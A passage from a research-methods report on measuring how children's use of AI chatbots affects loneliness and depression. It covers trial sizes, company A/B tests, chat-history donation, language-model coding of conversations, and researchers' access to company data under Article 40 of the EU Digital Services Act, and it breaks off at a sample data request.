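Adults can agree to trial conditions that nobody should assign to a lonely child. In a trial that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano published in 2025, 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social lives. But a trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

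A larger trial, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent in every condition. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this last result is as open to reverse causation as any survey finding. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The trial of giving up AI assistants by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, did randomise use, and loneliness fell by 0.10 SD. A trial that assigned teenagers individually would need about 3,100 of them to detect an effect that small, or about 2,000 if it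 adjusted for baseline scores that correlate 0.6 with later ones.

Results from trials with adults don't transfer directly to 14-year-olds. A 40-year-old who talks to a chatbot for a month already knows how to make friends, but a 14-year-old who does the same may miss out on learning how. Teenagers may also get a different version of the product. If a design harms adults, researchers have a good reason not to assign it to children. If it appears harmless in adults, researchers still know little about its effects on children, but they have a better case for a short, closely supervised trial with older teenagers who already use something similar.

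### Measuring wellbeing in companies' own experiments

Technology companies run randomised trials called A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare, for example, how long each group stays. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) reports that platforms run hundreds of experiments every week, and that only employees and occasional academic collaborators can conduct them.

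The scholars commissioned by DSIT advise the government to explore rules requiring companies to collect and share aggregate results on outcomes such as mood during these tests, especially for children and adolescents. This recommendation is not government policy. The longer feasibility study described similar proposals for large companies but declined to comment on them.

A chatbot company might test a warmer tone on a random sample of its 13-to-17-year-old users. At present, it might only count their messages. Under the proposal, it would also ask some of them how lonely they feel and publish the average for each version. With a million teenagers per version and a response rate of only 2%, it could detect a difference of about 0.03 SD, far smaller than any school trial could. The result would apply to the current product and could be ready within weeks. Some outcomes wouldn't need a questionnaire.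 Ravi Iyer, quoted by Computer Weekly, wants companies such as Meta to study whether product changes affect children's sleep, including whether children use the products between midnight and 5am.

Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *How to assess platform impact on mental health and civic norms* notes that they have reasons not to look at how their choices affect anything other than growth.

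The main objection is that the users in these experiments have not agreed to take part in research. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week to see whether their own posts would change. The effects were tiny, but the study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014, and the journal added an expression of concern about consent. Accepting a company's terms of service isn't informed agreement, especially for a 13-year-old.

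Defenders can reply that the company would test the warmer tone anyway, and that measuring loneliness exposes nobody to anything new. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If a company may give the warmer tone to every teenager without asking, it is odd to object only when the company gives that tone to half of them and measures their loneliness.

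This reply works for harmless changes, but companies don't need equipoise to run a product test. A company could test an AI companion that begs users not to leave, and adding a loneliness questionnaire wouldn't make that test acceptable. The questionnaire also gives the company sensitive information about a child's mental health. A fair version of the proposal would require independent review of tests on minors, let users decline the questions, and forbid the company from using the answers for anything else.

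*How the DSA can enable a public science (2025)* argues for another route, in which EU rules would let approved outside researchers run A/B tests on platforms, with appropriate consent and oversight. That would meet the objection more fully, but fewer teenagers would take part, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. In the UK, outside researchers are still waiting for access even to platform data, which is a much smaller step than running tests. Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, complained in June that the government had yet to publish a plan for providing it.

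Results that companies are required to report could also mislead. If the warmer tone drives unhappy teenagers away, a questionnaire shown only inside the app will make that tone look good for mood, because they won't be there to answer. Companies would have to contact everyone in the test, including those who had stopped using the app. They should also register each test before it starts, so that they can't publish only flattering results.

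## Measuring what children do with AI

Researchers have to find out what each child does with chatbots, whatever study design they choose. The 14-year-old from the first section could tell them in a questionnaire, but she may not remember how many nights she confided in ChatGPT last month. Software on her phone could count the nights, though it might miss what she typed on a school laptop. Her chat history would show almost all of her chatbot use, but it would also reveal her friends' secrets to the researchers.

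### What each tool records and misses

| Tool | Records | Misses | Cost in privacy | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What children remember and are willing to report, including their reasons | Forgotten or embarrassing use, and AI that children don't recognise as AI | Low | From about 9. Parents can answer for younger children but see only some of the use. |
| Several short surveys a day | Use and mood over the past few hours | Whatever happens around the surveys a child ignores | Moderate | Teenagers with their own phones |
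| Passive sensing | Which apps a child uses, when, and sometimes what the child types | School laptops, friends' phones and often voice, browsers and AI inside other apps. It can't tell who is holding a shared tablet. | High if it records typing | Any age, if the child has a device |
| Screen capture | Everything on the screen, including the AI's replies | Other devices and spoken conversations | Very high | Older teenagers |
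| Donated chat history | Both sides of the saved conversations on one account, from any device | Deleted chats and other accounts. It can't tell who typed on a shared account. | High, but the child can remove parts first | From 13, the minimum age for most popular chatbots |

Questionnaires are cheap and can show things that logs can't, such as whether a child found the chatbot helpful or had told anyone about it. McBain and colleagues asked about both. But small changes in wording can change the answers. In an earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025), the question covered advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous". The later survey added "stressed", which may explain part of the rise from 13.1% to 19.2%.

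People also forget routine behaviour. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked adults who take part in paid online studies whether they had ever used AI to help complete one, and 11% said yes. Yet among 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose chat histories the researchers could check, 68% had done so. About 63% of people on the study platform use ChatGPT weekly, so if those 408 are typical of them, at least 40% of those asked should have said yes. When the researchers asked in a way that concealed individual answers, the figure rose only to 14%. Forgetting, or not counting a quick question as help, may therefore explain more of the gap than embarrassment does.

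Short surveys several times a day leave participants less to remember. A phone survey might ask a teenager how she feels and whether she has told a chatbot anything personal since the last survey, which would help researchers see whether a low mood or the conversation came first. In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 adolescents aged 13 to 18 this way for two weeks, and the average response rate was 74%. Few teenagers would keep it up for years, so a cohort study could run the surveys for two weeks at each wave. The quarter of surveys that go unanswered are a problem if teenagers ignore their phones when they feel worst.

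Screen capture software takes a picture of the screen every few seconds. In 2020, Nilam Ram and colleagues published a study of four 14- and 15-year-olds whose phones had produced more than 500,000 screenshots. Many children use AI inside other apps, and screen capture can record this. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites surveys in which 20% of American teenagers reported using Meta AI and 31% of British 9-to-17-year-olds reported using Snapchat's My AI. But a screenshot of a group chat also contains messages from children who never agreed to take part. Families could instead share their phones' own usage totals, such as those from Apple's Screen Time. *What is the best way of collecting data donations* (Asensio, Bosch and Roberts, 2025) reports an experiment on how to collect them. Those totals show only how long someone spent in an app, so researchers can't use them to tell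 whether a child was asking a chatbot about chemistry or confiding in it.

### How errors weaken a link or create one

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) gives the best estimate of how well people report their use of technology. It combined 66 comparisons of reported and recorded use and found an average correlation of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). In a subset of 49 comparisons, the average report came within 5% of the average record only three times, and overestimates were as common as underestimates. Only two of the 66 comparisons involved adolescents specifically and none involved chatbots, so 0.38 is at best a rough guide to how well children report their use of AI.

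Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and depression is 0.10. If the errors in teenagers' reports are random, and so unrelated to their mood, the correlation that researchers observe is

0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038

or about 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, a study needs about 780 teenagers. To detect one of 0.038, it needs about 5,400.

This calculation is right only if the records are perfect. If the records correlate 0.8 with children's real use, and their errors are unrelated to those in the reports, then the reports correlate 0.38 / 0.8 = 0.48 with real use. The true correlation of 0.10 would then appear as about 0.05.

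Errors that depend on mood are more dangerous than random errors because they can create a link where none exists. For example, a study might include 200 depressed teenagers and 800 others, with both groups chatting with AI for an average of 20 minutes a day. The depressed teenagers remember their longest nights and report an average of 30 minutes, while the others correctly report 20. If the reports have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, depression and reported use correlate at 0.13. That is more than three times the correlation that remained in the previous example, where random error weakened a real link.

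There is some reason to expect such errors. One of the researchers behind the meta-analysis writes in Flux that distressed people seem to be even worse at estimating their use. Larger errors will tend to raise the average reported use, because most children's real use is close to zero and nobody can report fewer than zero minutes.

Comparing teenagers with themselves over time removes only errors that stay the same. If a girl reports double her real use at every wave, her answers still show whether her use rose or fell. But if she exaggerates only when she feels low, her answers will show a within-person link between chatbot use and low mood even if her use never changed. Researchers who take both measures from the same questionnaire can't detect this error.

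If some participants also supply records, researchers can check whether depressed teenagers' reports exceed their records by more than other teenagers' reports do. If the errors are random, researchers can also correct the result for the whole cohort. For example, dividing by 0.38 changes an observed correlation of 0.038, give or take 0.03, to 0.10, give or take about 0.08. The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty in the same proportion, so it can't make up for a small sample.

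### The Aura study

The study by Maheux and colleagues is the main example of passive sensing of children's AI use. It used Aura, the monitoring app described in the first section, which combines data from all of a child's phones and tablets. Aura's keyboard, which records typing, is optional. The researchers used internet traffic to detect use of ChatGPT but not other AI apps, because they couldn't reliably identify the others that way.

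The seven months of records leave out Thanksgiving week and the Christmas holidays, when a lonely child may have more time to chat. Of the 8,218 children with any keyboard data, the researchers kept the 6,488 with at least 14 days of it, including 10 school days. They compiled the list of generative AI apps from app stores and from the apps the children had used. Less popular apps needed at least 1,000 reviews to be included.

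The first section gave the share of each age group that had ever used such an app. The table shows more demanding measures.

| Age | Children | At least 3 minutes in total | Any use between 10pm and 4am | Mean minutes a day, users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 215 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.17 |
| 8–9 | 522 | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.63 |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 15.9% | 7.2% | 2.50 |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 34.7% | 16.4% | 2.45 |
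| 15–17 | 1,246 | 41.7% | 22.2% | 2.33 |

Users aged 10 to 12 averaged slightly more time than those aged 15 to 17, but their median was half as high (0.14 minutes compared with 0.28). A few very heavy users raised the younger group's average.

The study missed AI in browsers and inside apps such as Snapchat, and it missed spoken conversations. The lack of spoken conversations may matter most for research on companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed adults' chat histories and found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges, compared with 13.7% of other exchanges. A record of typing alone would therefore leave out a good deal of the use that worries parents.

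A day without data is also ambiguous, because the child may not have used chatbots or may have turned off the keyboard. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a follow-up using the same app, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) suspect that children turn off the keyboard for their most explicit conversations. Shared devices also make it hard to tell who is using a chatbot. Eight of the chatbot users in the follow-up were one year old, according to the birth years their parents had entered.

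Aura cost between $5 and $16 a month, so its customers may be richer than average. They may also be more watchful, or have bought the app because their child was already in trouble online. Their children may use chatbots less because parents can block apps, or may use them on a friend's phone to avoid being seen. The researchers note that a national survey found similar use, 51% among 13-to-18-year-olds. This is only mildly reassuring, because errors in Aura's figure could cancel out. Failing to count browser use would lower the figure, while an unusually troubled group of children could raise it.

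Families could not decline to take part in the study by Maheux and colleagues, because an ethics committee waived individual consent for the de-identified data. But families still selected themselves by buying the app, so the approach does not remove self-selection bias, although Maheux and colleagues write that it does. The study also did not measure mood. A cohort that linked such data to each child's depression scores probably could not rely on the same waiver, as the section on parental permission explains.

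### Donating a chat history

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues asked 300 adults to use this right and donate their ChatGPT histories, and paid each of them $5 for the conversations. About half of the donors lived in the United States. People outside Europe can also use ChatGPT's export function, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 1,252 histories that people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria had exported.

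In a careful donation, the 14-year-old would first request the export in her account settings and download it to her own device. She would then open it in a program supplied by the researchers that runs entirely on that device. The program would pick out the conversations and ignore the file containing her name, email address and phone number, which Karnam and colleagues also chose not to collect.

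Next, the program would search the conversations for names, addresses and phone numbers and replace them with labels such as "person" or "place". If it does this on her device, the researchers never receive the original text. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* removed names automatically as soon as the files arrived, which is simpler but requires donors to trust the server. Both methods may miss phrases such as "the goalkeeper in my brother's team", which identifies someone without naming them. *YouthSafe* (2025), a study of young people's chats, checked the results by hand, but this requires a person to read the conversations.

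She would then look through what remained, delete anything she wanted to keep private, and send the rest. Character.AI users did this with a browser tool built for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). She should be able to do it without a parent watching, or she may delete the conversations that matter. The program could record how many messages she deleted from each month, but not their content, so that researchers know where the gaps are.

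Donors also need to know what will happen to their data after they share it. In a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), some participants could choose which data to share, for what purpose, where researchers would store it and for how long. The consent form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that the researchers couldn't delete their histories later, because nothing would link a history to its donor. Researchers running a longitudinal study have to keep that link in order to match chats with later depression scores, so they can and should delete a history on request.

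Teenagers may not understand from a consent form what donating their data involves. In *Meaningful informed consent*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) had 20 people think aloud during a data donation. A cohort study could test its own donation program in the same way with a few teenagers.

Donation rates vary widely. Sehgal and colleagues obtained ChatGPT histories from 767 of 2,884 eligible adults (27%). When they later asked those donors for a different file, 55% supplied it. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) reports interviews with 15 young people recruited through their parents, 11 of whom (73%) shared chats. In the two-week trial by Yap and colleagues, 78.9% of adolescents donated Instagram data and 65.8% donated TikTok data.

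The higher rates come from young people who had already joined a study, as cohort members would have. But a sample of 15 is tiny, and teenagers may be more willing to share their Instagram records than their chatbot conversations. A team planning a cohort should probably assume that fewer than half of its members will donate their data.

People who donate will also differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 237 donors tended to have used chatbots for longer and to disclose more to them, while people with higher wellbeing and more intense use were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results to account for it. Such a model can't fully correct for unmeasured reasons for not donating, such as having something to hide.

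Even a complete history covers only one service. Of the 408 donors whom Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. A school account may also belong to the school, so the girl might not be able to export it herself. (Records requested directly from companies, the subject of the next section, could fill some of these gaps.)

If teenagers refuse to share any text, a program could count the messages on their device and send only the counts. The Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* describes a tool for WhatsApp and similar services, and notes that even the frequency and length of messages can reveal patterns in people's social lives. Counts would show that a girl writes to a chatbot every night, but not that she writes about a quarrel.

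### Coding conversations for purpose and risk

Researchers need to sort conversations before they can analyse them. A codebook defines the categories, such as homework or role-play for purpose, and self-harm or violence for risk. The codebook for the Aura follow-up has 11 themes. The researchers applied it to records of everything one child typed into one app on one day, and a record could have several themes. Of 42,355 records, 62% involved using AI as a tool, 15% involved violence and 15% involved sexual role-play. Only 3% involved seeking support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, yet 12% of the children had done so at least once. Researchers should report both figures, because readers who see only the first might conclude that few children seek such support.

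Long-term studies produce more conversation text than people can read. Some of the 253 Character.AI conversations collected for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) took up to 40 minutes each to read. Researchers usually have a language model apply the codebook and check its results against human coding.

The check starts with two people who code the same records independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading. If each applies a theme to 7% of records at random, they will agree on 87% of records by chance, mostly because neither applied it. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed chance. If they actually agree on 96%, it is

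κ = (0.96 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.69

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The two coders in the Aura follow-up agreed on 96.1% of individual decisions, with an average kappa of 0.704. They settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared the model with the settled answers. The model scored 0.807 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every theme equal weight.

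That is a respectable result, but the test used only 360 records. If they were a random sample, about 11 involved support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, too few to show how well the model detects it. False alarms are a particular problem with rare themes. Suppose 300 of 10,000 days involve confiding. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other days will produce 270 correct flags and 485 false ones. It classifies about 95% of days correctly, yet nearly two thirds of its flags are false. When a theme serves as the exposure, people should therefore check a large sample of the flagged days.

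Other studies vary in how well they checked their models' labels. Karnam and colleagues used a model to classify whether someone was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion, and it was right 72% of the time. It also couldn't process conversations above a certain length. This limit and formatting errors excluded fewer than 250 of 138,231 conversations, but a study of heavy companion use needs to include its longest ones.

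In a study lasting several years, researchers should keep every wave's text, with permission, and code all of it with the same version of the model at the end. Otherwise an update to the coding model could look like a change in the children. They should also repeat the human check at each wave, since slang changes. Adult volunteers coded the chats for *YouthSafe*, and adults may take a teenager's joke about dying of embarrassment literally, so teenagers should help write the codebook. (Anyone who reads the chats may come across a child in danger, and the section on responding to harm covers what they must then do.)

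### Why minutes are a poor summary

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked the histories of 766 adults to their scores on a depression questionnaire. Among adults with at least moderate symptoms, mental health came up in 5.7% of conversations, compared with 3.1% among the others, and loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2%, compared with 0.8%. They also held 14.2% of their conversations between 11pm and 5am, compared with 9.7%. A study that recorded only minutes of use would have missed these differences. A language model assigned the topic labels, and nobody had checked them against human judgments, but the times of day didn't depend on those labels.

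The study measured depression only once, so it can't show whether ChatGPT affected depression. The results also show that chat histories can't replace a depression questionnaire. Of the people the researchers flagged from their language as having at least moderate symptoms, only 34% had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

Total time may also mostly reflect a use the researchers didn't mean to study. In the Aura follow-up, children typed the most on days that involved violence, followed by days that involved sexual and romantic role-play. If heavy users in a cohort turned out to be unhappier, confiding might have little to do with it. Time is also hard to compare between voice and text, since ten minutes of talking and ten minutes of typing contain very different amounts of conversation.

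Counting the days on which a teenager confided in a chatbot is more useful. The target trial described earlier defines exposure this way, as at least four days in four weeks. Every cohort member can report that number in the monthly questionnaire, and researchers can check those reports against donated chat histories. They can also use the histories to record how many of the confiding conversations took place after 11pm and whether the chatbot suggested talking to a parent or friend.

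## Getting data from AI companies

If a 14-year-old donates her ChatGPT history, researchers can read what she wrote and what the chatbot replied. They probably can't tell whether OpenAI's software classified her as an adult or flagged one of her messages as a sign of danger, because only the company has those records.

### What only the company can show

Companies often try a new model on some users before others, so two students in the same class may get different chatbots under the same name at the same time. Researchers can use scripted test messages to estimate roughly when a product changed, but the company's logs could give the date for each account.

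Testers can type prompts to see whether ChatGPT recommends a crisis line, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did. Only OpenAI can count how many real teenagers were referred to one, and how many its software flagged but didn't refer. OpenAI also knows which accounts its age prediction moved to the teen version. Researchers need this information when they use the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a natural experiment.

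Company records also cover children who would never join a study, including those whose parents would refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a cohort with 2,000 weekly users would include about three such people in a given week. OpenAI can count such people among hundreds of millions of users, but it gave no separate figure for minors.

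### Public and non-public data under Article 40

The strongest legal route to such records is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the article gives researchers two separate rights.

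Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company and don't need to work at a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Those risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, so a study of chatbots and teenage depression should qualify.

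This right is little help in studying chatbots, because teenagers' conversations with them aren't public. It may be more useful for collecting old forum posts as a baseline, since the Commission designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT.

Even public data have been hard to get. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that the DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible", which leaves companies to decide what to include. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a nonprofit, found that TikTok made civil society groups work in a restricted "clean room" that prevented meaningful analysis. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

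Article 40(4), which covers non-public data, is the provision that matters for chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data researchers can request, including individual users' histories, records of how moderation systems changed, and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use the test results to learn from companies' experiments on teenagers without running any themselves.

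### From the university to the company

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants records from ChatGPT. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the team can apply through an online portal to the coordinator in either the Netherlands or the country where the company has its EU base. OpenAI's base is in Dublin, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides either way. The Dutch coordinator would only make an initial assessment and forward it with the application.

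The team has to meet seven conditions:

- Every applicant belongs to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the project.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential.
- They need the data they request, for the period they request, and ask for no more than the purpose justifies.
- The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them.
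- They will publish the results free of charge.

Applicants can be anywhere in the world, but Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires applications in English or Irish. If the team wants personal data, it also has to name a legal basis under EU data protection law. The Commission's rules point to public interest or legitimate interests, not consent, which is why records of children who never joined a study could lawfully reach researchers. (The next section covers what ethics committees ask for.)

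If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that fixes when and how the team gets access. Because the records are so sensitive, the team would probably have to work in a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Each researcher has a personal login, and the operator logs who opened what. OpenAI couldn't add its own conditions, such as forbidding standard statistical software. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the regulator monitors compliance and can withdraw access at any time.

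OpenAI could ask the coordinator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. Commercial interests may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. Outsiders can't easily challenge a company's claim that it doesn't have the data. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) compares applicants to diners who order without knowing what is in the kitchen. Companies have to publish a catalogue of their data, but it doesn't have to be complete.

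| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Coordinator and company appoint a mediator | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

Van de Kerkhof puts the total at up to 150 working days before any extension, but that excludes the time for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator. With that time included, a company that used every step could make researchers wait about 33 weeks. The coordinator can decline to mediate, and the company can go to court at any point.

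### The first year of applications

The procedure for requesting data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) opened on 29 October 2025. A month earlier, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 116 respondents, 103 planned to apply within a year, and they expected to make 602 requests in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. Coordinators across the EU had received 49 requests by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

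In May, a Commission official said that none of these applications had produced any data yet, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications for non-public data, according to the live notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also called the companies' data catalogues highly superficial.

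In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, published the same month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) seem to contradict this. They write that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate Google, but in its press release AlgorithmWatch says only that it is requesting the data.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give the most detailed account of a rejection. Their team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also hadn't said enough about their independence,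 their data security, what they would publish, or why they needed that data for that period.

Two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The applicants had written the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

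Most of those faults look fixable, and later applicants have guidance that this team lacked. Weller noted that coordinators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval, so some delayed applicants may still get access. Still, a cohort study takes a serious risk if it can't answer its main question without company data. It should use those data, if they arrive, to improve on measurements it already has.

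### ChatGPT becomes a "search engine"

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. Press reports give different dates for when the new duties begin. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December 2026, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* gives the end of January 2027. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives the end of November in its summary but four months in the article itself.

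The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". If OpenAI received notification on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December. Researchers should therefore be able to request data from the start of January. A team that applied on 4 January would be due a decision around the end of April, but could wait until about September for the data if OpenAI used every step in the table.

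It isn't settled whether the designation covers ordinary chats. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which answers prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users, but that figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT can reply to the girl's account of her quarrel without searching the web, so OpenAI could argue that the conversation isn't use of a search engine. There is a precedent for such a split. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

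However, the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The DSA also requires companies to assess risks from the "related systems" of a designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one. The broader reading makes more sense for research on minors, because the Commission lists effects on minors and on mental wellbeing among the risks OpenAI has to assess, and a teenager is more likely to become dependent on the conversation than on the search results. But until the Commission or a court decides, a team should write its request so that part of it would still be valid under the narrower reading.

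Most dedicated companion apps are too small for Article 40 to apply. Character.AI had about 20 million users worldwide, less than half the number it would need in the EU alone. In 2024, Replika's founder claimed about 30 million sign-ups worldwide, including people who had stopped using the app, so it must have been below the threshold too.

Researchers may find it easier to get data on chatbots that are built into designated services. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source says ChatGPT would have been treated differently if it were part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Researchers might therefore use Instagram's designation to request data on Meta AI. Snapchat's My AI is a harder case because it appears among the user's messages.

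### Britain, the United States and voluntary schemes

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system for giving researchers access to data for studies of online safety. So far the Act has led to reports but no data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the latest report, from an expert group co-chaired by Amy Orben and Katharine Dommett. The group recommends clearer rules on collecting public web pages, common standards for data donation, and a new independent body to vet researchers and manage secure access to company data.

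Of the three, only the new body could supply records such as safeguard logs, and it is the furthest off. Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the body's governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. In the meantime, a British team can apply in Dublin, but only to study risks in the EU, so it couldn't count on getting British teenagers' records.

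American regulators can force companies to hand over information, but researchers have no general right to it. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's owner and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. The FTC can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can publish a summary of what it learns, but it has to protect trade secrets, and outside researchers can't analyse the companies' answers. The summary may also take years to appear. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

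According to Boutopoulou, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would give American researchers a right of access to data, is back in the Senate. The 2023 version covered services where people mainly view what other users have posted, so it probably would have excluded ChatGPT.

Voluntary schemes can start sooner because they don't need a law. In January 2024, Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, announced a pilot on Instagram and young people's wellbeing. The center would choose up to seven projects, and Meta would supply up to six months of records on participants who agreed, such as how many accounts they followed and how long they spent on the app. The records would leave out posts and messages. That is a reasonable compromise for a social network, but a similar scheme for chatbots would leave out the most important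 information, which is in the conversations, unless the company also labeled each conversation by purpose.

OpenAI has shown that a company can study its users' conversations on a large scale. In 2025, its researchers used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. But the study wasn't about minors, and OpenAI decided what to measure.

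Companies can also end voluntary access whenever they like. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later. For a study planned to last five years, that is a strong reason to prefer a legal right, even a slow one. (Company research grants raise other problems, which the section on funding discusses.)

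### Why company records are not enough

ChatGPT's logs contain no depression scores. If a girl stops writing at night, she may be sleeping better, using another app, or too unwell to type. With only the logs, researchers would have to guess her mood from her use of ChatGPT, so they could not study how one affects the other.

The company may also be wrong about which users are minors. Suppose 80,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and age prediction correctly identifies 80% of them but also labels 5% of adults as minors. The company's records would then list 64,000 minors and 46,000 adults as minors. Adults would make up 42% of the people in a study of those records, and the study would miss the 16,000 minors labeled as adults.

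Both problems are easier to solve if researchers can link company records to a cohort whose members' real ages and moods are already known. The girl would have to agree to this. The team would then give OpenAI the email address of her account and a random code. OpenAI would place her records under that code in a secure environment, where the team would add her questionnaire answers. An outside organisation should run the environment, which the Commission's rules allow, so that OpenAI never sees her depression scores. OpenAI would still learn that she is in the study, and the consent form has to tell her so.

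Records on everyone else are still useful because they show how unusual the volunteers are. Suppose 12% of all teenage accounts are active after 11pm on most nights, compared with 6% of accounts in the cohort. Researchers can make up for the shortage of night-time users by giving more weight to those in the cohort, but they can't correct for other differences between these volunteers and the night-time users who didn't join, such as having parents who allow them to take part.

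### A sample request

In this request, the team asks whether the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens changed how often 13-to-17-year-olds in the EU received crisis referrals, and how many minors the age prediction missed. The request assumes a cohort that includes 1,500 ChatGPT users of that age who have agreed to let researchers link their records.

| Part | Data fields | Why the team needs them |
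|---|---|---|
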